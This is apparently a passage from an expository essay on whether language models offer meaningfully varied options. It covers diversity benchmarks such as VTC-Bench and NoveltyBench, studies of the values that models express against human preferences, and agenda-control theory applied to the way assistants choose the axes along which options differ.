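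*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines "different" separately for eight types of task. Two answers to a request for a Spanish-speaking country are different if they name different countries. If someone asks how many divisors 196 has, the answer should stay the same, and only a different method counts. Riddles are different if they vary in creative elements such as theme or structure, and advice is different if it expresses another view. A question with a single correct answer calls for no variety.

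In a test of these definitions, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o's responses as the same or different. Half the people used their own judgement and half followed the definitions, and the majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90. Language models that applied the definitions had correlations between 0.90 and 0.94 with the unguided group, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for differences in vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier.

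The comparison somewhat favours the new definitions because, in two of the three methods Jain and colleagues used to produce pairs, they prompted GPT-4o for the kind of difference the definitions describe. Their annotators judged whether responses would seem meaningfully different to a user, but a difference can be obvious without affecting a choice, as with the traveller's lake and harbour.

One NoveltyBench prompt shows how much the definition matters. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, it suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

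| What makes two suggestions different | Distinct suggestions |
| --- | --- |
| Any difference in the wording of the reply | 5 |
| The spelling of the name | 4 |
| The sound of the name | 3 |
| Whether the name begins with silver or the moon | 2 |
| Whether the name is poetic or plain | 1 |

An owner who will call the horse across a field has three names to choose from, but one who wants a plain name has no choice. The eight researchers who answered the same prompt did come up with the plain names Tony, Monte and Greg.

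### Counting useful results

*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) presents VTC-Bench, a benchmark of five tasks in which a program can check both whether a result works and whether it is new. It uses these instead of tasks like naming a horse, where people might disagree indefinitely about the results.

| Task | Attempts | What counts as valid | What makes a result distinct |
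| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecule design (164 requests) | 20 | A molecule with the requested properties | Its scaffold, meaning its rings and the links between them |
| Repository repair (230 security flaws) | 10 | A code change that passes a test for the flaw | The set of functions it modifies |
| Bug finding (188 programming problems) | 5 | A test input on which correct programs agree | The groups of faulty programs it exposes |
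| Differential diagnosis (302 medical cases) | 5 | A diagnosis on the reference list for the case | The medical concept, whatever the wording |
| Evidence search (739 questions) | 10 | A passage on the reference list for the question | The part of the answer it supports |

*Validated Task Coverage*, or VTC, measures the distinct useful results in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{VTC}(y_1, \dots, y_k) = u\!\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \tau(y_i)\right).$$

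For each attempt $y_i$, the function $\tau$ returns the set of useful results it contains, which is empty if the attempt fails. The union of these sets removes repeats, and $u$ then counts the remaining results or, if there is a fixed target, gives the share of the target found. As in Nehring and Puppe's measure, each attribute counts once no matter how many options have it.

To reduce the effect of luck, Le Bronnec and Yokota collected more attempts than they needed and averaged over every possible group of $k$. For repository repair, they collected 20 attempts per flaw and scored groups of ten. A repair that appeared in two of the 20 attempts has a 76% chance of appearing in a group of ten, so it adds 0.76 to the expected count.

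The study tested four models with publicly available weights: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model ran at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At each setting, it ran with and without *thinking*, which means writing out reasoning before answering, for a total of 24 configurations.

Repository repair is the clearest case of different measures ranking the models differently. At a temperature of 1.2 with thinking turned off, 58% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's patches passed the test, compared with 49% of GLM-4.7's. DeepSeek also produced more textually different passing patches in ten attempts, 5.21 against 4.69. But its patches modified only 1.61 different sets of functions on average, while GLM's modified 2.04. An engineer who wants a choice of where to fix the flaw would therefore get more options from GLM.

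Le Bronnec and Yokota then measured how much coverage a developer would lose by choosing configurations for their surface diversity. For each task, they compared the average coverage of the five configurations with the highest surface diversity to that of the best configuration. The shortfall averaged 11.0% over the five tasks. It was 25.0% in repository repair but only 3.2% in bug finding, so surface diversity is sometimes a reasonable guide. Choosing by the quality of a single attempt did about as badly, with an average shortfall of 12.1%.

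Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because five configurations can't all match the best one. The five configurations with the highest coverage average about 3% below the best across the tasks, and 4% below it in repository repair, according to their published scores. Relying on surface diversity therefore widened the shortfall by about 8 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points in repository repair.

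The surface measures were also better than a plain comparison of texts, because in four of the tasks they counted only results that had passed the validity check, such as patches that fixed the flaw. The measure for evidence search was cruder. It compared the wording of answers written from the selected passages, and the shortfall was 16.2%.

### Which ways of asking produce more

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, and both exceptions were in molecule design. In 25 of those 38, the average attempt got worse. So someone who will read ten answers may want a higher temperature than someone who will read only one.

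The gains varied greatly in size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without thinking went from 1.95 to 2.80 distinct scaffolds in 20 attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking went from finding 33.6% of the reference diagnoses to 34.1%. Thinking had less consistent effects. It improved the average single attempt in 44 of 60 comparisons, but coverage in only 36.

A more obvious way to get variety is to show the model its earlier answers and ask for something different. Le Bronnec and Yokota tried this with eight configurations, using 20 attempts for molecules and five for the other tasks, and compared the results with the same number of independent attempts. They didn't tell the models which earlier attempts had worked.

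| Task | Average change in coverage | Configurations that improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecule design | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Evidence search | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Bug finding | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Differential diagnosis | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
| Repository repair | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

The average for molecules covers results ranging from −22.0% to +46.5%. In bug finding, when models were asked for different test inputs, they produced about a third fewer distinct ones but exposed about as many kinds of bug.

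In differential diagnosis, the share of proposed diagnoses that were on the reference list fell in all eight configurations, from 20% to 9% in one of them. A model that has already listed the likely illnesses probably lists unlikely ones when asked for another list. In repository repair, the pass rate and the number of textually different patches changed much less than coverage did. The models may have responded to the request by rewriting the fix inside the same functions, though this is a guess.

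The same technique did well in NoveltyBench. When Zhang and colleagues showed three models their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, the models roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers. Asking for unique answers without showing the earlier ones made little difference. The test's prompts included jokes, opinions and names, for which a new answer can seldom be wrong, whereas a new patch still has to fix the flaw. Asking an assistant for "something different" is therefore safest when unusual answers are as likely to be good as common ones.

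### Where the variety goes

Several studies from 2026 look for the point at which models lose variety. Most measure surface variety, so a reported loss may or may not matter to a user.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied *post-training*, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. It can have three stages, in which the model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers that pass a check. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released copies saved after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

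The "Think" version was trained on reasoning written by only two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity in the first stage and hardly any later. The "Instruct" version was trained on a wider range of sources and lost 38% in the first stage, then another 23 percentage points from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Think ended with 38% of the original diversity and Instruct with 34%. Models that skipped the first two stages kept 93% but were much less accurate. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered made them less accurate and didn't restore the diversity.

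These figures describe surface variety, including variety among wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks using only correct answers. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so the model had lost variety among correct answers. In one programming test, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety had been among wrong answers. Variety among correct answers is closer to useful variety, although two correct answers can be far apart in an embedding and equally useful to the person who asked.

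Karouzos and colleagues' best evidence that the variety was useful comes from *majority voting*, in which a program takes the most common of 16 answers. On algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. Voting improved one by 7% and the other by 15%, and the one that improved more had twice as much diversity among its correct answers. This variety is useful to a program that counts votes, but a person choosing a holiday may need a different kind. The researchers also caution that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

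The requested format can also affect variety. Software often asks models to reply in JSON, a text format for data, and an app that lists hotels might well do so. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", each four times in plain chat and four times with a request for JSON. For "Pick a word", "serendipity" rose from 41% of answers in chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

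The models mostly became more like one another. Within a single model, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Only six of the 44 models showed a statistically significant change individually, and all six moved towards the common answers. XML had a similar effect to JSON across all prompts, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect.

Parikh counted exact words and chose questions whose answers are all equally valid. The study therefore measures surface variety and can't show that anyone is worse off. If recommendations behave the same way, people who consult several AI systems for independent opinions would be most affected. Parikh asked for one word at a time, so we can't infer from the results whether a list of eight hotels is less varied in JSON.

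In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) instead used a functional measure, the share of distinct answers as judged by the NoveltyBench classifier. They had four models reason in one of 14 languages other than English and then answer in English, and the share rose by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average. Qwen3-8B went from 4.3 to 5.4 distinct answers in 15, while its quality score fell by about one point out of 100. This counts as useful variety if the classifier is right, but the classifier agreed only modestly with people in Jain and colleagues' study.

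### Who decides what is distinct

VTC-Bench comes closest to measuring decision-relevant diversity, because its definitions follow from the purpose of each task. They still leave out things that an individual chooser may care about. Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that the set of modified functions shows where a patch intervenes but not whether two patches use different strategies. For example, a patch that rejects suspicious input and one that cleans it up and continues count as one result if both change the same function, although users whose input gets rejected would notice the difference. Conversely, two patches that add the same check in different functions count as two results.

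The fixed reference lists have a similar limit. A reasonable diagnosis that is missing from the list gets no credit, so a model that suggests an illness the doctors overlooked scores no better than one that repeats itself. The benchmark designer chooses the dimensions in advance, as a modeller does when generating alternative plans for a sewer system.

Le Bronnec and Yokota had good reasons to define a distinct repair by a visible rule. They wanted scores that anyone could reproduce, and a language model's judgment of each difference would be harder to inspect. An engineer who disagrees with their definition can see it and substitute another.

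In one test with molecules, GLM-4.7 in its best configuration produced 11.05 distinct valid molecules in 20 attempts. These had 6.31 distinct scaffolds, and 4.56 distinct ring systems when the links between rings were also ignored. Qwen3.6-27B ranked first by number of distinct molecules, but GLM-4.7 ranked first by both scaffolds and ring systems. The rest of the ranking was less stable, and only two configurations were in the top five for both scaffolds and ring systems.

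Recounting under several definitions takes little effort and shows which conclusions depend on the designer's choice of definition. Other benchmarks could include the same check. But it tests only the definitions someone has thought to try. All three of these concern a molecule's structure, so they would be of little help to a chemist who mainly cares about the cost of making it.

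## Do AI-generated options differ on the values over which people differ?

A program can check whether a patch fixes a security flaw, but it can't determine which reply is best for someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One person would like a reply that draws on their faith, another would prefer one that leaves religion out, and neither reply is wrong. If an assistant offers four secular replies, the religious person gains very little from being able to choose among them.

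*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate its research. The researchers compared the values people prefer in chatbot replies with the values that 21 language models express, then built Community Alignment, a large collection of human choices.

### Two dimensions of values

The researchers described how people's values differ using two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. They found these dimensions with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why answers to many questions are correlated.

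- *Traditional versus secular-rational.* Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and put more on reason and individual autonomy.
- *Survival versus self-expression.* Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress the environment, equality for minorities and a say in decisions.

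The questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions cover topics such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, so the dimensions might have no bearing on a request for productivity tips. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States). Participants chose among prepared replies, described a better one if none suited them, and wrote their own preferred replies to four more prompts. Of the four value dimensions the researchers considered, which included individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles, Inglehart and Welzel's two distinguished people's preferences most clearly.

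### What people chose

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, 15,000 in total. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each participant 20 of them, each with four short replies.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies. One reply to each prompt was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then selected by hand one from each end and one balanced answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions. A participant scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational (or self-expression) reply, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional (or survival) one, and the researchers averaged these scores for each dimension.

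Most averages were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries hardly differed, perhaps because the prompts were not political. An assistant that used the user's nationality to choose which values to cover would therefore do badly.

Some of this spread must be due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension. The main scores exclude choices of the default reply, which Americans chose 61% of the time. A typical American's score on a dimension is therefore based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they could easily look like a committed traditionalist.

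People chose the default reply 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other replies, which gave that side two of the four places. When they included the choices again, scores leaned towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational. The default suited many people well, but participants preferred one of the alternatives in 39% to 65% of cases, depending on the country, and they could choose those alternatives only because they were offered.

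### What the models wrote

The researchers then gave the same prompts, with no mention of values, to 21 models and sampled 20 answers to each prompt from each model. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply from the survey and judged which was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive. On replies the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 80–84% of the time for the secular-rational dimension and 88–91% for the self-expressive one.

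In English, nearly every model's responses expressed secular-rational and self-expression values on average. Models also leaned this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce an essay about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

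Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the English answers match only 41% of human preferences. They found the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method overstates the match in one way, because it includes people who are far more secular than any model, and understates it in another, because it leaves out all the times people chose the default. The figure is therefore a rough measure of overlap and doesn't mean that people would dislike 59% of the answers.

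The contrast between scattered people and clustered models is also partly due to how the scores are calculated. A model's score averages over all the prompts for a dimension, so chance affects it much less than a person's score, which is based on three choices. The judge also almost never declared a tie, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced reply counted as fully secular. But chance would scatter the models in every direction, so it can't explain why nearly all of them ended up in the same corner.

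### Four samples and a request for diversity

In preference studies, people usually see at most four answers at a time. When the researchers sampled four answers independently from one model, on average only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. (The main text says that 60–80% of sets lacked one or the other, which doesn't fit these averages.) Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since answers in different words can still express the same values.

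The researchers then asked each model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

In *negatively correlated sampling*, including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. The idea is older than language models. Determinantal point processes, which are probability models for drawing varied sets, work this way, and so do some voting rules for electing committees.

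Negative correlation alone can't explain the improvement, though. If a model gives a traditional answer to a prompt with probability $q$, four independent answers include at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^4$. With $q$ unchanged, negative correlation can raise this to at most $4q$, or 1 if $q$ is above a quarter, which is never more than 1.46 times the independent figure. Coverage could therefore have risen from 15% to at most 22%, and from 30% to at most 44%. The rest of the increase must come from a higher $q$, so the request made the models write traditional and survival-oriented answers more often, as well as spreading them across sets.

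That fits the researchers' view that models know about these values but don't express them by default. Continuing to sample would also be inefficient. If $q$ were the same for every prompt, 15% coverage would imply that about 4% of answers were traditional, and reaching 60% coverage would take 23 independent answers. It would take even more if $q$ varied between prompts, as it surely does.

### Why uniform candidates teach nothing

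Developers often adapt a model to people's preferences by showing them several candidate answers and recording which they choose. If the candidates don't differ in some respect, the choices contain no information about it. A standard model of such data gives the probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the answers' positions on axis $j$ and $w_j$ is again the person's weight on it. If $a_j = b_j$, then $w_j$ drops out of the formula, and a million comparisons would reveal nothing about it. Small differences help a little, but the information in each comparison shrinks with the square of the gap. A tenth of the gap means roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

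Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset focused on conversations about values. They compared three sources of candidate answers: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from one model asked for diverse values. To simulate a person who cared about only one of the four values, they had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best fitted that value.

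They used the judge's choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. *Prompt steering* shows the model ten earlier prompts with the chosen answers. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to reproduce the chosen answers. *Direct preference optimisation* also trains it to make the rejected answers less likely. *Group relative policy optimisation*, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards it when the judge prefers its new answers to candidates in the dataset. The same judge then compared each adapted model with the original, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

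The table gives the average win rate over the eight combinations of method and model, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, diverse values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 51% (49–53) | 51% (50–53) | 59% (54–70) |
| Traditional | 51% (49–62) | 55% (51–59) | 72% (53–83) |
| Self-expression | 57% (43–68) | 56% (50–63) | 81% (64–96) |
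| Survival | 50% (40–58) | 59% (49–65) | 73% (43–88) |

The methods learned almost nothing about three of the four values when one model generated the candidates independently. Using 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but far less than asking one model for diverse candidates. Diverse candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering towards survival values with the smaller Llama, which reached only 43%, compared with 53% for the larger one. Ten examples may not make it clear enough which value to follow.

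Diverse candidates also helped with the two values that models already favour. This follows from the formula, because a learner can't infer that someone prefers secular answers if every answer is secular.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same judge to label the data and grade the results. They defend this choice, which may look circular, by saying that their experiment tests whether a method can learn the judge's preferences, and that even a flawed judge works for this purpose. That seems right for the negative result. But the experiment didn't measure any person's preferences, so it can't show whether a religious user would like the adapted model's answers. The researchers describe the positive result as weaker, because they showed an improvement on only two dimensions and people's values differ on many others.

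The numbers also come from older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have all replaced. Current models may cover more or fewer values by default, but the argument about learning doesn't depend on which model writes the candidates.

### A dataset built from varied candidates

Community Alignment applies the method to people. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, participants saw three answers generated by asking for diverse values and one default answer. Including the default seems sensible, given how often people chose it in the survey. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and these explanations could reveal concerns outside the two dimensions.

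The participants were less varied than the researchers had hoped. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions, most were well educated, and those over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers balanced part of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't do so by education.

*CommunityBench* (2026) instead avoids uniform options by selecting from comments people posted on Reddit. Its program rejects comments that are too similar and mixes popular with unpopular ones and positive with negative ones. This ensures that the options differ in popularity and mood, but two comments could differ in both and still express the same values.

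### Coverage of views that people actually hold

Other tests take their viewpoints from people's own words or votes rather than from dimensions fixed in advance. They draw on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which uses *Overton pluralism* to mean presenting a spectrum of reasonable responses.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions on topics such as gun control. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people by their votes. They counted a model as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

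On average, the models covered 35–41% of the viewpoints, but 69% were covered by at least one of the eight models. This seems to conflict with the finding that 21 models offer little more variety than one, but the comparison is uncertain. About 60 people, split into several groups, rated the answers to each question, so some group averages rest on only a few ratings. The best of eight noisy averages will sometimes pass the threshold by luck.

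*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which takes its viewpoints from 1,200 Reddit threads on politics, economics and personal disputes. It splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and checks how many groups a model's answers cover. Coverage fell when users' messages revealed their beliefs. Someone who mentions her opinion in passing may therefore see fewer opposing views without having asked to.

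One of the paper's reviewers objected that PluralEval counts viewpoints across several sampled answers, while a user normally sees one. But coverage of the whole set is the right measure for someone choosing among several options. A language model judges whether an answer matches a viewpoint, and in a check of 100 cases it agreed with people 80% of the time. Mundada and colleagues report that it mostly erred by being too lenient, so true coverage is probably lower than measured. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) similarly found that models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains.

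Neither benchmark represents everyone who uses these systems. Mundada and colleagues accept that Reddit's users are demographically skewed and that the results apply to that platform. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that studies of coverage tend not to discuss which topics models leave out. A coverage score of 40% could mean that a model omits minor variations on common views, or that it omits every religious view.

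### Why the request worked here

In VTC-Bench, asking for something different reduced the number of useful diagnoses and repairs, probably in large part because unusual ones are often wrong. An unusual reply to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" has little risk of being wrong. When GPT-4o was given that prompt with a request for diverse values, one of its answers offered a friendly break and another suggested five minutes of work first, both of which are reasonable.

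Sampling for variety can reduce accuracy on mathematics problems. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests a method that picks ten varied attempts from a pool of 100. On a set of school-level problems, it raised the average number of distinct answers from 1.54 to 1.70 compared with ordinary sampling. But the share of correct attempts fell from 68% to 57%, and the chance that at least one of the ten was correct fell from 92.5% to 91.5%. Each problem has only one correct answer, so any additional distinct answers are wrong. Another method in the same test, stochastic beam search, produced 2.91 distinct answers and at least one correct attempt 93.8% of the time, so more variety doesn't always lower the chance of getting a correct answer.

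VTC-Bench gives no credit for invalid results, while the coverage figures of 60% and 53% count any answer that expresses the value, however clumsily. When asked for diversity, Llama-3.3-70B began one reply to the procrastinator with "As someone who values productivity", which few people would want from a chatbot. For Community Alignment, the researchers told the model to avoid such openings. If some of the added answers are caricatures, a traditional user gains less from them than the coverage figures suggest.

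There was also more room for improvement in values than in diagnosis. Independent answers almost all had the same values, so even a crude request could add something new, whereas independent attempts at a diagnosis already covered about a third of the reference list in some configurations.

Finally, the request for "diverse values" told the models how their responses should differ, and the researchers measured variety in that same respect. An engineer who asks only for a different patch doesn't specify how it should differ. Asking for patches that modify different functions would be a closer equivalent, and might work better if the flaw can be fixed in more than one place.

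## What happens when the AI picks the axes along which options vary?

The researchers who asked models for "diverse values" had decided in advance how the answers should differ. Most people who ask an assistant for several options don't specify how they should differ, so the differences depend on the assistant's defaults.

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant to suggest eight cameras for her front door. She would like to save money, but she cares even more about privacy. The eight cameras vary widely in price and colour, but all of them send their recordings to the manufacturer. When every option is the same on an axis, choosing among them can't change the result on that axis, so the assistant's default stands.

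### What a fixed axis costs

The formula for selection gain puts a number on her loss. Let savings, privacy and colour vary independently among the cameras the assistant could suggest, each with a standard deviation of 1. Her weights are 0.6 for savings, 0.8 for privacy and zero for colour. If all three axes vary in the list, the standard deviation of utility is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1,$$

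and picking the best of eight gains her 1.42. If only price and colour vary, $\sigma$ is 0.6 and the gain falls to 0.85. The list still varies fully on two axes, so it looks like a real choice, and as far as price goes it is one. To bring the gain back to 1.42 by adding more cameras of this kind, the assistant would have to list about 70, and all 70 would upload her recordings.

She also ends up with a cheaper camera, because price is now the only thing she can choose on. Her pick is on average 1.42 standard deviations cheaper than a random one, compared with 0.85 when privacy varied too. A person who saw her purchase, or an assistant that learned from her choices, would take her for a bargain hunter.

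Fixing an axis can still leave her better off. Let $d$ be the privacy of the default, in standard deviations above the average camera. Her pick from the fixed list is worth $0.8d + 0.85$, which exceeds 1.42 once $d$ is above about 0.71. Few people would complain that an assistant only suggested cameras with safe wiring. But she has no influence over privacy whether the default is good or bad, so she depends on the default suiting her.

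No assistant can avoid this entirely, because a short list can't vary in every respect. Two options differ in only one direction, and each further option adds at most one more, so eight options span at most seven. If there are eight or more axes, some set of weights makes all eight options worth the same. The assistant therefore has to neglect some direction, and the harm depends on how much the chooser cares about it.

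### Constant, tied or hidden

An axis can also vary without helping the homeowner much. Suppose each step up in privacy comes with an equal step up in price. Privacy and price each vary as much as they did in the best list, but the higher price offsets most of the benefit of more privacy, so the standard deviation of utility is only $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. She gains 0.28, a third of what she gained when privacy didn't vary at all. She can get more privacy only by paying the higher price that comes with it in the list, and she won't see a cheap, private camera even if one exists.

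Alternatively, the cameras may differ in privacy, but their descriptions don't mention it. She then picks the cheapest and gets whatever privacy comes with it. Her expected gain is 0.85, the same as with a constant default, but her actual gain now also depends on how private that camera happens to be. The table shows her pick in each case, with savings and privacy in standard deviations from the average camera.

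| Privacy in the list | Savings of her pick | Privacy of her pick | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varies independently of price | +0.85 | +1.14 | 1.42 |
| Is the same for every camera | +1.42 | The default | 0.85 |
| Rises in step with price | −1.42 | +1.42 | 0.28 |
| Varies, but she can't see it | +1.42 | 0 on average | 0.85 |

Each failure needs a different remedy. If the list leaves out privacy, adding a line about where each camera stores its recordings would fix it. If every camera offers the same privacy, that line wouldn't fix the list, but it would show the buyer that she needs a different one. If privacy rises with price, she already has the information and needs a list in which the two vary separately.

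### The power of whoever makes the proposal

Political scientists have studied a similar power, which they call *agenda control*. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that alone can propose a budget. Voters can accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The public body, called the *agenda setter*, wants the largest budget that will pass.

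Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 50 and she dislikes overspending as much as an equal amount of underspending. If the fallback is 20, she will accept anything up to 80, since both are 30 away from her ideal. The setter proposes 80 and she votes for it, though it leaves her no better off than the fallback. With a fallback of 40, the setter could get at most 60, and with a fallback of 50, no increase at all.

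Romer and Rosenthal prove that a worse fallback never reduces, and may increase, the budget that an electorate approves, provided the fallback is below what the median voter wants. They conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means having no service. They suggest testing the model in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain amount without a vote, depending on what they had spent in 1916. If the theory is right, a district that spent less in 1916 should later approve a larger budget than an otherwise identical district that spent more.

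Variety on one axis can get people to accept a poor default on another. The eight cameras vary in price, but on privacy they too are a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose the homeowner's fallback is a local shop's camera, with average price and privacy. She would refuse a single averagely priced suggestion from the assistant if its privacy was any worse than the shop's. If the assistant suggests eight cameras with different prices, her favourite is worth 0.85 more than average on price alone, so she would typically accept privacy as low as 1.1 standard deviations below average.

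A setter has even more power over a group if she can make one proposal after another. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when a group decides issues with two or more dimensions by majority vote, whoever controls the sequence of proposals can usually lead it from any starting point to any other. Suppose three friends have agreed to split a £90 refund equally, and the first friend may propose changes.

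- She proposes £40 for herself, £50 for the second friend and nothing for the third. The first two vote for it.
- She proposes £60, nothing and £30. She and the third friend vote for it.
- She proposes £89, £1 and nothing. She and the second friend vote for it.

The second friend would have done better to look ahead, but foresight doesn't always help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who anticipate later proposals and an agenda setter who can't commit to what she will propose next. Under a condition that holds in many settings, including dividing money, the setter still gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point.

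This part of the theory doesn't apply to someone choosing alone. If her preferences are consistent, each proposal she accepts is better for her than the one before, so a series of proposals can't make her worse off, though she may end up with less than she could have had. The result could apply to a family or committee that votes on an assistant's plans one after another.

The analogy's other weak point is the setter's motive. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, notes that we can predict the outcome only if we specify the rules and what the setter and voters want. A school superintendent wants a bigger budget, but an assistant may have no aim of its own regarding privacy. All eight cameras may upload recordings simply because most popular cameras do. In that case the theory can't predict whether the default favors privacy. Whatever the motive, the homeowner lacks influence over privacy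 because the cameras are alike in that respect. The setter model would fit much better if a company built the assistant and earned more from cameras that upload.

In *The Gravity of Optimization*, the statistician Tian Zheng (2026) argues that a default can arise without anyone intending it. If people don't examine a system's goal, the system inherits one from a source such as the market, the available data or whatever is easiest to measure. As the tool becomes more convenient, she says, its users stop questioning that goal. Her essay has no data, but older experiments have tested whether people notice what someone has left out.

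### Why a chooser may not notice

Some of the inattention is reasonable. If the homeowner only wants to know which of the eight cameras is best, she is right to ignore privacy, since they are all equal on it. Privacy matters again when she asks whether any of the eight is good enough, but nothing in the comparison prompts her to ask. The essay on Schneier on Security suggests that people are so used to menus that they don't notice the loss, and that when they do, they usually assume efficiency requires it.

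The most relevant experiments used fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to assess risks by sorting the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a tree lacks some of its main branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives a fuller account of the numbers. Three groups of college students saw trees of reasons a car might not start. One group saw a tree with six branches, while the others saw a tree with only three because the researchers had removed the rest. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

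| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

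If students had allowed for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have risen to 46.8% for the first pruned tree and 61.1% for the second. Instead, they moved most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

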